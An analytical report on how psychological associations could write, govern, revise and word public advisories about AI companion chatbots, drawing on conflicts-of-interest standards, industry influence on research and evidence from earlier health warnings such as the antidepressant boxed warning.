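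Candidates should declare their interests before the association appoints them and update the declaration at each meeting. The network's form, which its chair completed in Schünemann (2025), *Declaration of Interests*, covers current employment and the three previous calendar years. An association should also ask about interests that matter more for AI, such as free computing credits, access to company data, fees for testifying in lawsuits, and open letters the candidate has signed.

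Industry funding is the easiest interest to recognise. Under the network's principles, nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. Access to data deserves the same scrutiny, even without payment. Prinstein (2025) told senators in written answers that researchers need large sets of anonymised conversations and access to training data and models. A researcher who gets these from a company has something valuable that the company can withdraw.

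Working for a digital health company can be a conflict of interest, just as working for an AI company obviously is. A start-up that sells a therapy chatbot would gain customers if an association warned people against using ChatGPT and recommended "clinically tested" products. The start-up's employees, and any professor who owns shares in it, should not vote on advice that would steer people from one kind of chatbot to another.

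Guild interest is harder to manage because it affects most of an association's members. Under the Institute of Medicine standards, clinicians who earn much of their income from services that a guideline covers have a conflict. Infection Control Today reported that, under the standards, a panel should include members with conflicts only when it cannot do its work without them, and they should be a minority. By that rule, a panel made up mostly of practising therapists should not decide whether a chatbot can replace a therapist. HMP Global Learning Network's *IOM Standards and Clinical Practice Guidelines* mentions a similar concern about guidelines in general, that they tend to promote more care rather than more effective care.

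However, the conflict affects some recommendations more than others. Therapists have a stake in advice to see a therapist, but hardly any in whether a companion app should make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The panel could therefore let its practising therapists discuss the recommendations they have a stake in but leave the vote to the other members. This takes no extra time if the chair notes before the meeting who has a stake in each draft recommendation.

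The association should also declare its own interests, including sponsorship, commercial products, lobbying and contacts with companies. For example, the American Psychological Association took part in a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office on suicide prevention and self-harm, along with Anthropic and Meta, according to Partnership on AI's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*. Attending seems sensible, since the companies control how their chatbots respond to suicidal users. But the association should disclose such contacts in the advisory, so that readers don't first learn of them from a critic.

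Critics of the 2015 video game task force complained mainly that its members had already taken public positions. Mitch Prinstein's record shows how such commitments can build up. He led the American Psychological Association's June 2025 report on AI and adolescents, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025). That September, he told senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". By January 2026, when he was about to step down as chief of psychology, he had signed an open letter asking Congress to regulate AI companions, according to its organiser in Thoma (2026), *AI and children's mental health*. None of this is improper, and associations often ask senior scientists to speak in public, but a sceptical reader would not see him as a neutral chair.

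More than 950 people have signed Thoma's *Open Letter to Protect Kids from AI Companions*, which calls for, among other things, independent safety testing before launch and company liability for psychological injury. Excluding every signatory from the panel would rule out many prominent psychologists but would still admit people who hold the same views and never signed. It would be better to choose members with opposing commitments and ask each to write down, before the review begins, what result would change their mind. Anyone who cannot think of such a result should give evidence to the panel instead of joining it.

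### How companies influence research

Even a panel without conflicts of interest has to rely on research that companies may have influenced. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence research without faking anything. A company can, for example, withhold unwelcome findings. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They also reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on the subject. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

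Researchers can also apply different standards to benefits and harms. In one study of well-being, Meta counted a benefit as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 10% of the time. Meta later worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, in which people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large 1.5% of the time, but the researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the figure to 7.6%. Their limit was 5%, so they reported no significant effect, although the result would have passed the test in the well-being study. The correction is good practice, but a reader who compares the two papers will think the evidence for benefits is stronger than it is.

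Companies also influence which questions outsiders can study. Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenage users, but the researchers cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

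Funding can bias a field even if every scientist is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company looks for researchers whose methods and opinions already suit it and funds them without interfering in their work. Those researchers publish more, get promoted and later review other people's papers. In medicine, studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report better results for the products than other studies do.

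Bak-Coleman and colleagues also suspect that many academics fail to disclose such funding. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received grants or fellowships, but they found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company. This gap is limited evidence of nondisclosure, because one grant can lead to several papers or none. Their direct observation is more persuasive. While writing the article, they came across numerous academics who had worked with or received money from a company without declaring it.

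Their article is a commentary built on examples, mostly from social media, so it does not show how far company influence has distorted research on chatbots. Company involvement does not always produce flattering results. For example, a trial OpenAI ran with MIT found that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier. A panel should record who paid for each study and who controlled the data, and check whether the conclusion would hold without the company's studies. It should not exclude those studies automatically.

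### Keeping the expertise without the vote

If an association excluded everyone with an interest, it would lose people with knowledge that outsiders lack. An engineer at a companion company could explain how the app selects which details about a user to store, or why a safety filter fails in long conversations. A therapist may have seen patients give up a chatbot. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves reject a complete separation between industry and universities, because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get.

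The usual compromise is to let people with conflicts of interest give the panel information but not take part in its decisions. A company engineer could answer written questions, attend for an hour and leave before the discussion. The association would publish the questions and answers so that outsiders could check them for self-serving claims. This process adds perhaps a week. Because the engineer's employer decides which answers to allow, the panel should also hear from a former employee or an independent specialist.

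Some expert groups give industry a larger role. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2025) included a Google vice president in its project on AI and mental health care and gave her job title in the list of participants. This suits a project that collects experts' answers to a set of questions, since readers can discount any answer they distrust. But an advisory presents a single conclusion in the association's name, so readers cannot tell how much each member influenced it.

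### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

Researchers who distrust industry money have also begun to work with campaigners. Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, announced in February that it was joining a new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with support from Prinstein and the University of North Carolina, Tristan Harris and his Center for Humane Technology, and the Human Change Foundation. The coalition later dropped "Harms" from its name.

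The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026 (*Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended (Chatterjee, *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, 2026). *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the fullest account. Organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. The speakers included Vivek Murthy and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after an intense relationship with Character.AI chatbots.

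Participants agreed on seven areas for research: mental illness, including crises and deaths; thinking and learning; relationships; identity and emotions; overreliance; how people acquire information and beliefs; and the development of children and adolescents. They also planned a living review, which the coalition will update as new studies appear, and agreed to coordinate funding opportunities and publicity for research teams and policy groups. In its existing literature review, the coalition describes the review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

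There is a good case for this arrangement. Campaigners know affected families, whom university researchers might take years to find, and they can bring findings to lawmakers quickly. Their funding does not give a company control over the data. Not all of them are hostile to the technology. In *What Is AI Doing to Humans*, the Center for Humane Technology accepts that AI can reduce symptoms of depression and support learning, and calls for better ways to measure its effects.

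The case against it is that selection can also work in the other direction. A foundation worried about AI will naturally support researchers who share its worry, and those researchers will publish more as a result, even if everyone is honest. The ties among the partners are already close. The Human Change Foundation pays for outreach by the university centre that Prinstein helps direct, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Tips for parents to keep in mind when shopping for devices*. One conference partner, the Future of Life Institute, sent an official who declared a "public health emergency", a conclusion the research agenda is supposed to test.

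The coalition's collection of personal stories illustrates both arguments. The coalition invites adults whose behaviour, mood or relationships have changed significantly after long use of AI to fill in an anonymous form. Like case reports, the stories could reveal new problems but can't show how common they are. Fairplay also advertised the form in an announcement about the threat from AI, so people with good experiences are less likely to see it or reply. Minors cannot take part, so the stories provide little evidence about the group that worries Fairplay most.

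Other researchers have met with the companies. eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health* describes a meeting of Stanford academics, youth organisations and companies including OpenAI and Character.AI. An association could learn from both groups but should not let either write its evidence review. It could use the coalition's living review as a list of studies, then run its own search for studies that found benefits or no effect. The association could rely more heavily on the review if the coalition published its inclusion rules in advance and had a sceptic check its ratings.

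### From the review to publication

Reviewers should not rate their own studies, as some of the people who wrote the 2005 video game resolution did. For a rapid review, one person can screen the articles while another checks a sample, and the team can start from an existing review and search only for newer work. These shortcuts will miss some studies, so the team should publish its search terms and list of exclusions to let critics point out what it missed.

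Panel members should vote privately on each recommendation before and after they discuss it, so that shy members are less likely to follow famous ones. The Institute of Medicine standards require guideline developers to describe and explain any differences of opinion about a recommendation. An advisory can do this by printing the final vote and a few hundred words from the dissenters, which takes a day or two to write up. Companies will quote the dissent, but they would find out about it anyway, and the association will look more honest if it reports the disagreement first.

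Two weeks is enough for about ten outside reviewers to comment on the draft, and they should include someone likely to dislike it. The panel should record each comment in writing, with its reason for making or not making a change. It can also send companies the passages that describe their products and give them five working days to correct factual errors. It should not show the companies the recommendations, and it should publish their replies.

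The board or council should approve the advisory or send it back with reasons, but not rewrite it. Otherwise, officials who answer to dues-paying members could insert a line about the importance of seeing a professional after an independent panel has finished its work. If the board insists on a change, the association should publish the panel's wording next to the board's. The association should also publish the declarations of interest, the votes and the sources of funding when it releases the advisory.

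### Expiry, revision and withdrawal

A guideline should state when its authors finished their evidence search and when they plan to review it. WHO also puts a review-by date on rapid advice. An association could set its advisory on AI companions to expire 12 months after publication. If nobody has reviewed the advisory by then, its web page should automatically display a notice that the advice has expired. A company may present the notice as proof that its product is safe, so the notice should explain that the advice expired because nobody reviewed it, not because the association changed its mind.

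Some events should prompt a check before the year is over.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New study | A trial or long-term study that could change a certainty rating | Reviewers assess it within 6 weeks |
| Product change | A major app adds romantic role-play or removes it for minors | Staff check within 2 weeks that the advice still fits the product |
| Serious incident signal | Several independent reports of the same failure, or a coroner's finding | The chair and two clinicians decide within a week whether to alert members |
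| Misuse of the advisory | Politicians or companies cite it for a claim it does not make | The association publishes a clarification within days |

A check will often leave the advice unchanged. Suppose the panel issues a warning when it puts the probability of harm above 20%, and its current estimate is 30%. If a new trial raises the estimate to 45%, the association should update its summary of the evidence but keep the same recommendation. If the estimate falls to 10%, it should withdraw the warning, even if that is embarrassing. It should still avoid constant rewriting, because parents who see the advice change every month may stop reading it.

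A public change log should give the date of each change, the old and new wording, the reason and who approved it. It should label each change as a correction if the advisory was wrong when the association published it, for example because someone misread a percentage, or as an update if the evidence or the products have changed since. Associations may be tempted to describe corrections as updates, and keeping the old wording in the log makes that harder.

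The association should withdraw an advisory if an error undermines its main conclusion, if a member hid a conflict that could have decided a close vote, or if following the advice now seems likely to do more harm than good. After a hidden conflict, the remaining members could vote again within a few weeks, and the association could reinstate the text if the result held. The withdrawn version should stay online at the same address with a clear notice explaining why it was withdrawn, because schools and clinics will still have links to it. The association should also write to the journalists, members and lawmakers who received the original, some of whom will have quoted it in documents the association cannot change.

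## How people respond to warnings and how to word them

A well-chosen panel can make an advisory more accurate, but the advisory's effect depends on what readers do with it. Researchers who measured responses to several earlier health warnings found that people often ignored the advice or took it much further than intended.

### How many families keep to screen-time limits

The best-known estimate of how many young children meet screen-time guidelines comes from a 2022 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* by Brae Anne McArthur and colleagues, which pooled 63 studies of about 89,000 children. About a quarter of those under two avoided screens entirely, as guidelines advise, and just over a third of those aged two to five stayed within an hour a day. *Screen Time Among Under-Five Children in India* (Khobragade and Shenoy, 2025) combined ten studies and estimated that children there averaged 2.22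 hours a day. WHO advises no more than one hour for children aged two to four, and none for younger ones.

Most families exceed the screen limits, but those who stay within them may never have heard of them. *Canadian 24-Hour Movement Guidelines for the Early Years (0–4 years)* cites a national survey in which 24% of three- and four-year-olds met the guideline's screen limit. These families cannot have been following the guideline, which came out after the survey, although earlier Canadian advice was similar. Three Australian samples cited in *Associations between the neighbourhood social environment and preschool children's physical activity* had rates between 17% and 25%. However, *Proportion of kindergarten children meeting the WHO guidelines* reports that 88% of kindergarten children in Beijing met WHO's screen limit when it was still new. Long kindergarten days or parents' own dislike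 of television are likelier explanations than the guideline, because few parents can have changed their habits so quickly.

Low compliance figures are equally poor evidence that advice has failed. A family that cut down from four hours a day to two after talking to a paediatrician would still count as exceeding the limit. To find out whether an advisory on AI companions changed anything, an association could send it to a randomly chosen half of the clinics it works with, wait three months, and compare families at the two groups of clinics. Even then, parents who had read the advice would have a reason to understate their children's use.

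### Mobile phones

In 2000 an expert group chaired by the biologist Sir William Stewart reported to the British government on mobile phones. The group found that the balance of evidence showed no adverse health effects. It still recommended a precautionary approach "until much more detailed and scientifically robust information" became available, and advised against children using mobile phones for non-essential calls.

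In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of WHO, classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic". According to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018), the agency considered the evidence limited for two kinds of tumour, glioma and acoustic neuroma, and inadequate for all others. The agency's categories describe how good the evidence is, not how large the risk is. Few people would guess this from the word "possibly", and many would have thought the classification meant that phones were dangerous.

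WHO later commissioned a systematic review on phones and cancer, which Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency and colleagues published in 2024. They found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more, and rated the evidence as moderate in certainty.

Stewart's group may still have been right to advise caution, despite this result. Shorter calls inconvenience people very little, so even a small probability of cancer could justify the advice. But it took 24 years to get a reassuring answer of moderate certainty, and in the meantime a temporary precaution became routine. Boehmert and colleagues list agencies in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain that have recommended precautions. A body that issues a precaution about AI companions "until we know more" should expect to repeat it for a long time,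 unless it sets an expiry date.

### When a precaution sounds like a danger

Officials hoped that precautions would reassure people worried about radio waves from phones and masts. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this on 246 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Innsbruck. All of them read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. Some also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure from phones as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or tightening the limits tenfold, as Switzerland had done in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog", a popular name for these radio waves, on a scale from 1 to 7.

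People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only the reassurance. The difference was statistically significant for two of the precautions and narrowly missed significance for the third. Half of the texts also included a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but it made no difference.

In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing mast sites. It did not significantly affect how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

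Boehmert and colleagues report that several later experiments also found that precautionary advice raises concern. But in one study, people became more worried after reading any brochure on the subject, including a purely technical one. Another found only weak signs of the effect in a sample of the Australian public, so students may react more strongly than other people. Boehmert and colleagues then sat 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi router, and those who had read official precautions reported no more symptoms than those who had not. Precautionary advice may therefore worry people slightly without making them feel ill.

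A warning about a real danger ought to worry people, so more concern is not in itself a harm. But readers seem to reason that experts would not recommend a precaution against something safe, and the reassurance in the Innsbruck texts did not prevent this inference. An association that writes "we have no evidence of harm, but keep your child away from it" should expect many parents to remember only the second half.

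### The boxed warning on antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2003 that young people taking antidepressants might be at greater risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In October 2004, after pooling 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients, it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a 2026 commentary by Pies and George Dawson, reports that about 4% of the patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch their young patients more closely, not to stop treating them.

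Antidepressant use still fell after the FDA's warnings. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) compared use in 11 health plans, covering about 10 million Americans, with projections based on trends from before the warnings. By the end of 2006, use among adolescents was 31% lower than projected, with about 1.5% receiving an antidepressant in a three-month period instead of about 2.2%. Use was also 24% lower among people aged 18 to 29, whom the FDA did not add to the warning until 2007, and 14.5% lower among those aged 30 to 64, whom it never added. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found no increase in psychotherapy to make up for the lost prescriptions, and no closer monitoring of patients.

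Over the same period, poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, rose 22% above the projection among adolescents and 34% among young adults. These increases amounted to 2 and 4 extra poisonings per 100,000 people, or about 77 among 2.5 million. The number of suicides did not change.

Stephen Soumerai, who had worked on that study, later led a systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024). He and his colleagues found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that after the warnings, mental health care declined and poisonings and suicide deaths rose markedly. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. HMP Global Learning Network quotes Soumerai as saying that the warnings may now do more harm than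 good. His review covered research he had contributed to, so others need to check that judgement.

*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) had already criticised much of this research. Its best argument is against using these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues cited a study to support this measure, but in the American part of that study, about a third of such poisonings were not suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues had quoted a more favourable figure, from Canada. Two of the researchers behind the cited study publicly objected to this use of their work and pointed to five other sources that showed no rise in suicide attempts or suicides.

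Two other objections by Spielmans and colleagues are weaker. They stress that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point, but few adolescents took the drugs to begin with, so 0.7 points was nearly a third of the expected level of use. They also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more overdoses of psychotropic drugs, but most of these poisonings involve tranquillisers, which a depressed teenager without a prescription may still find at home.

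Lu and colleagues also counted poisonings by any drug, and by that measure the increase among adolescents shrank to 14% and the increase among young adults disappeared. Because the warnings reached the whole country at once, anything else that changed in those years could have affected the figures.

An earlier, much-cited study had attributed a 14% rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the warnings. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the boxed warning came only in October 2004, and that the further rise the study predicted for 2005 did not happen. The FDA issued its first advisories in 2003, so the timing is a weaker objection than the failed prediction. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, complain that opponents of the warning cited research of this kind misleadingly.

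The evidence that American treatment declined is therefore strong, the evidence that suicide attempts rose is disputed, and the evidence that the warning caused deaths is weaker still. The decline in treatment was not inevitable, since *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that after similar warnings, use of the main type of antidepressant rose in Britain and fell only slightly in the Netherlands.

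The American case should still trouble anyone drafting a warning. People whom the FDA had not warned changed their behaviour, while doctors apparently did not do the one thing it had asked of them. Newspapers contributed to this. Lu and colleagues quote the *New York Times* headline "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". More than 20 years later, people still misstate the warning. Pies reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that it covers "homicidal" behaviour, which it does not.

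In October 2026, Britain's medicines regulator decided to make its own warnings more prominent by adding a boxed warning to patient leaflets (MHRA, 2026). It also expects manufacturers to include with the medicine a card explaining when and how to get help. The regulator said it did not aim to discourage use, and that patients should not stop taking the drugs before speaking to a health professional. Telling people what not to do in response to a warning is a sensible precaution, but it is too early to know whether this will prevent a decline like the American one.

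### What a warning about AI companions might do

Antidepressants have been through many more trials than AI companions, so there is better evidence of what people lose by giving them up. Because antidepressants require a prescription, a doctor can supervise a patient who stops, but nobody supervises a teenager whose father deletes her chatbot after reading the news.

An association might recommend professional care instead, but that care is often unavailable. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026) reports that 550,610 children and young people were waiting at the end of November 2025, 53% of them for more than a year and 30% for more than two. The college has an interest in more funding for its members' services, but the figures come from the National Health Service.

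The table lists four possible side effects of warnings, what researchers and officials have documented about each, and what else would have to be shown to conclude that a warning caused it.

| Possible side effect | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63% of young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one | A warning would lead more of them to hide it |
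| Shame | A 2015 review of 144 studies linked stigma to a lower likelihood of seeking help for mental illness | A warning would make companion users ashamed, and they would then avoid asking for help |
| Abrupt loss | Many Replika users described grief when the company removed erotic role-play in 2023; people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder as their access was about to end | People who stop because of a warning, or whose parents make them stop, would feel much the same |
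| Loss of support where no care is available | Long waiting lists in England; no increase in psychotherapy after the antidepressant warnings | Chatbots were helping the people on those lists, and a warning would end that help |

Concealment is probably the most likely of the four among teenagers, because hiding an app is easier than giving it up. It would also undermine the rest of the advice, since parents cannot watch for signs of trouble if they do not know their child uses the app. An association can reduce this risk by asking parents to find out about their child's use before restricting it. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests non-accusatory questions, such as "Can you show me how it works?" and "How are your friends using it?"

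Distress after an abrupt loss could affect adults too. In the documented cases, a company or a research team decided when access would end. Someone who chooses to stop may find it easier, especially if they can do it gradually. Until there is evidence either way, an association risks little by telling people they can cut down over several weeks and save conversations they care about. But if a companion is encouraging someone to harm themselves or reinforcing a delusion, the conversation should stop at once, and a family member or clinician should help with what follows.

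### Admitting uncertainty without losing trust

An association may worry that readers will stop trusting it if it admits how little it knows. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with nearly 5,800 people. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

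On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figures was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could easily have been chance. When the researchers pooled four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, but hardly affected trust in the people who had produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range had no measurable effect on trust.

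These were fairly narrow ranges around familiar statistics. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested a harder case early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. Even this wide range lowered trust in the number only slightly and did not affect trust in its source. A sentence that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range could lower trust in both.

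Associations should therefore give ranges when they have them. But for most effects of AI companions, the main problem is the quality of the studies, which a range does not capture. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less (by 0.25 standard deviations) and thought eye protection less effective (by 0.19) than people who saw no rating of the evidence. People told that the evidence was high quality reacted much like those who saw no rating.

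Schneider and colleagues see a dilemma, since honesty about weak evidence may make people less likely to take a useful precaution. But their results also show that readers assume the evidence is good when the rating is left out, so an association that omits it misleads them. People are right to trust weak evidence less. If advice is still worth following, because it requires little effort and the possible harm is serious, the association can explain that instead of hiding that the evidence is weak. The researchers also found that people understood "quality of evidence" slightly more easily than "certainty of evidence", so the first phrase may be better for a public text.

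False confidence can also reduce trust in an association later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a trial in which people read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine and then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among those whose first announcement had mentioned uncertainty. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, which reports the trial, acknowledges that a confident message can have benefits at first. An association that expects to revise its advice within a year should give more weight to the later effect on trust.

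Gretton and Mastroianni also report that disagreement among experts tends to lower trust more than other kinds of uncertainty do, so a body that publishes its panel's dissent may lose some trust. In one experiment on COVID-19, experts lost less credibility when guidance changed if people had been told in advance that it changes as science progresses. A similar reassurance did not help in a Spanish study when it came in the same message as the uncertain information, so an association should probably explain how it revises advice well before it has to revise any. None of these experiments tested advice about chatbots, and most measured trust only once, minutes after people had read a short text.

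### Rules for the text

"Antidepressants double the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour" and "the risk rises from about 2 in 100 to 4 in 100" describe the same result, but a parent can judge how worried to be only from the second. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* advises communicators to avoid relative risks and upper bounds, such as "up to 40% of users". An advisory should give the absolute risk with and without the product, out of the same number of people and over the same period.

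Nobody yet knows how often AI companions lead to the most serious outcomes, but an advisory can still give a count and explain its limits. For example, it could state that chatbot use seemed to worsen the illness of 38 Danish psychiatric patients, and add that this number is not a rate.

A warning should describe the people it concerns by age, diagnosis or habit, so that they can recognise themselves in it. "Vulnerable users" could mean almost anyone, and few people think of themselves that way. Naming a habit, such as often cancelling plans in order to chat with an AI companion, is also less likely to shame people than calling them lonely. The warning should also name people who don't need to act, because its effects can spread well beyond the group it was meant for, as the decline in antidepressant use among American adults shows.

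An advisory should list warning signs that a parent or friend can see. The American Academy of Pediatrics lists changes in sleep or regular activities, social withdrawal, and time with an AI application replacing other interests or responsibilities. It also lists mentions of an AI friend, but this is a weaker sign because some teenagers will say it as a joke. Any of these signs can have other causes, such as bullying or a break-up, so the advisory should present them as reasons to start a conversation, not as proof that a chatbot is to blame.

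An advisory should recommend actions that its readers can take. Most families exceed screen-time limits, and most would probably not follow an instruction to delete every chatbot either. The Academy suggests smaller steps, such as choosing the most protective privacy settings and reminding teenagers that they need not tell a chatbot the truth. It also helps to recommend an action for a set period. "Keep your phone out of the bedroom for a week and see whether you sleep better" is easier to try than "reduce your use". If the advisory recommends professional help, it should explain what to do while waiting for an appointment.

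Every version of the advisory, including the summary for journalists, should give information about crisis help near the top. In the United States, people can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, they can call the Samaritans on 116 123. The advisory should tell readers to call the emergency services if someone is in immediate danger, and to stay with the person. It should never imply that people must give up the chatbot to get help, since someone who expects a lecture may not call. Staff should check the numbers whenever they review the advisory.

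### Two sentences rewritten

Both of the original sentences here are invented. The first is overconfident:

> AI companions are addictive and make children lonelier, so parents must delete them immediately.

A better version for American parents would be:

> As a precaution, we advise parents not to let children under 18 use chatbots for romantic or sexual role-play. We do not know whether it harms them, because no study has followed children long enough to find out. This advice does not cover homework or ordinary conversation. If your child already has a chatbot partner, ask what they like about it, then agree on a date to stop. If your child talks about suicide, call or text 988 now, whatever you decide about the chatbot.

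The new version drops "addictive" and "make children lonelier" because no trial has established either. It names the one use of chatbots with the strongest case for a precaution, and excludes others so that parents don't ban everything. "As a precaution" comes first because a journalist who quotes only one sentence will probably quote that one. The agreed date replaces "immediately" so that children are less likely to hide their use or lose the chatbot abruptly. That is a guess about how families will behave, and the association should test it with some of them before publication.

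The second sentence is too vague to be useful:

> Vulnerable individuals should exercise caution when using AI companions, as some risks may exist.

Nobody could disagree with this or act on it. A version for one of the groups it might have in mind would be:

> If you have ever had psychosis or mania, show this page to someone you trust. Ask them to tell you if you start sleeping much less or talking about secret messages or a special mission. If a chatbot agrees with ideas like these, end the conversation and contact your doctor or mental health team the same day. Doctors have described patients whose chatbots encouraged such beliefs. This evidence is of very low quality, and nobody knows how often it happens. We advise acting on it because asking someone to watch for these signs takes little effort and a relapse can be dangerous.

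The new wording replaces "vulnerable individuals" with people who have a particular medical history, which they usually know about. It replaces "exercise caution" with two actions, one to take while well and one for an emergency. The reader has to involve a friend in advance because someone who is becoming delusional may not notice the signs. The new wording also replaces "some risks may exist" with a description of what doctors have seen and a plain statement of how weak the evidence is. That statement will probably make some readers take the advice less seriously, so the last sentence explains why it is still worth following.

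The new version is several times as long as the original, and most people who use chatbots don't need it. An association could leave it out of the general advisory and give it to psychiatric clinics to hand to patients and their families.

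## When an advisory asks for laws

Families can ignore a warning about AI companions or follow only the parts that suit them. A law leaves them less choice, and it also binds companies and people who never read the warning. An association that moves from "this may harm your child" to "Congress should ban this" therefore needs evidence of harm and also reason to think that the law would change what companies or users do, that this would reduce the harm, and that the reduction would outweigh the law's drawbacks.

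### What a ban has to show

The threshold for a warning was *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *H* is the gain if the product is harmful and *C* the loss if it is not. For a law, the threshold also depends on *e*, the share of the possible gain that the law achieves. If the law still causes the whole loss, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *eH*). An age check could have this effect if every adult has to pass it but the teenagers most at risk get round it. With *H* at 4 and *C* at 1, a fully effective law is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 20%. If the law achieves only a quarter of the gain, the probability has to pass 50%. These numbers are invented, and evidence about chatbots alone is not enough to estimate *e*.

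There is some reason to expect age limits to have little effect. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told senators that 10 to 20% of children under 13 use generative AI on their devices, although the platforms are supposed to exclude them and some parents use controls or monitoring apps. His source was an unpublished manuscript. Stricter checks might keep more children out, but they would need testing.

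Even a law that works requires a value judgement. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the LEAD Act, a bill to limit minors' access to companion chatbots. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), he worried that its broad restrictions could accidentally become a total ban. PYMNTS (2025) reports his argument that young people cannot be prepared for a future full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". A psychologist may know more than a governor about how teenagers form attachments, but that knowledge cannot determine how far the state should restrict one 16-year-old's freedom to protect a more vulnerable classmate.

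Psychologists also disagree with one another about laws. The California Psychological Association sponsored a bill on AI in psychotherapy in 2026. Souter (2026) reported in *Bills to regulate AI ‘therapy’ may miss the mark* that the chair of the Vermont state psychological association's legislative committee had concerns about that state's bill on AI therapy but did not oppose it outright.

### Campaigning, and keeping the science separate

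If an association leaves the laws to others, lawmakers will still act, and companies will advise them. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. JCOTS concludes from experience with social media that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and that scientific evidence alone cannot provide timely solutions.

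Associations also know things that a lawmaker drafting a bill may not. Prinstein told the senators that "therapist" and "psychotherapist" are unregulated titles in most states, while "psychologist" and "social worker" are more often restricted to people with a licence. A law that only stops chatbots from claiming a licence might therefore allow one to call itself a therapist. An association can point this out without evidence from clinical trials, and doing so could change the wording of a statute.

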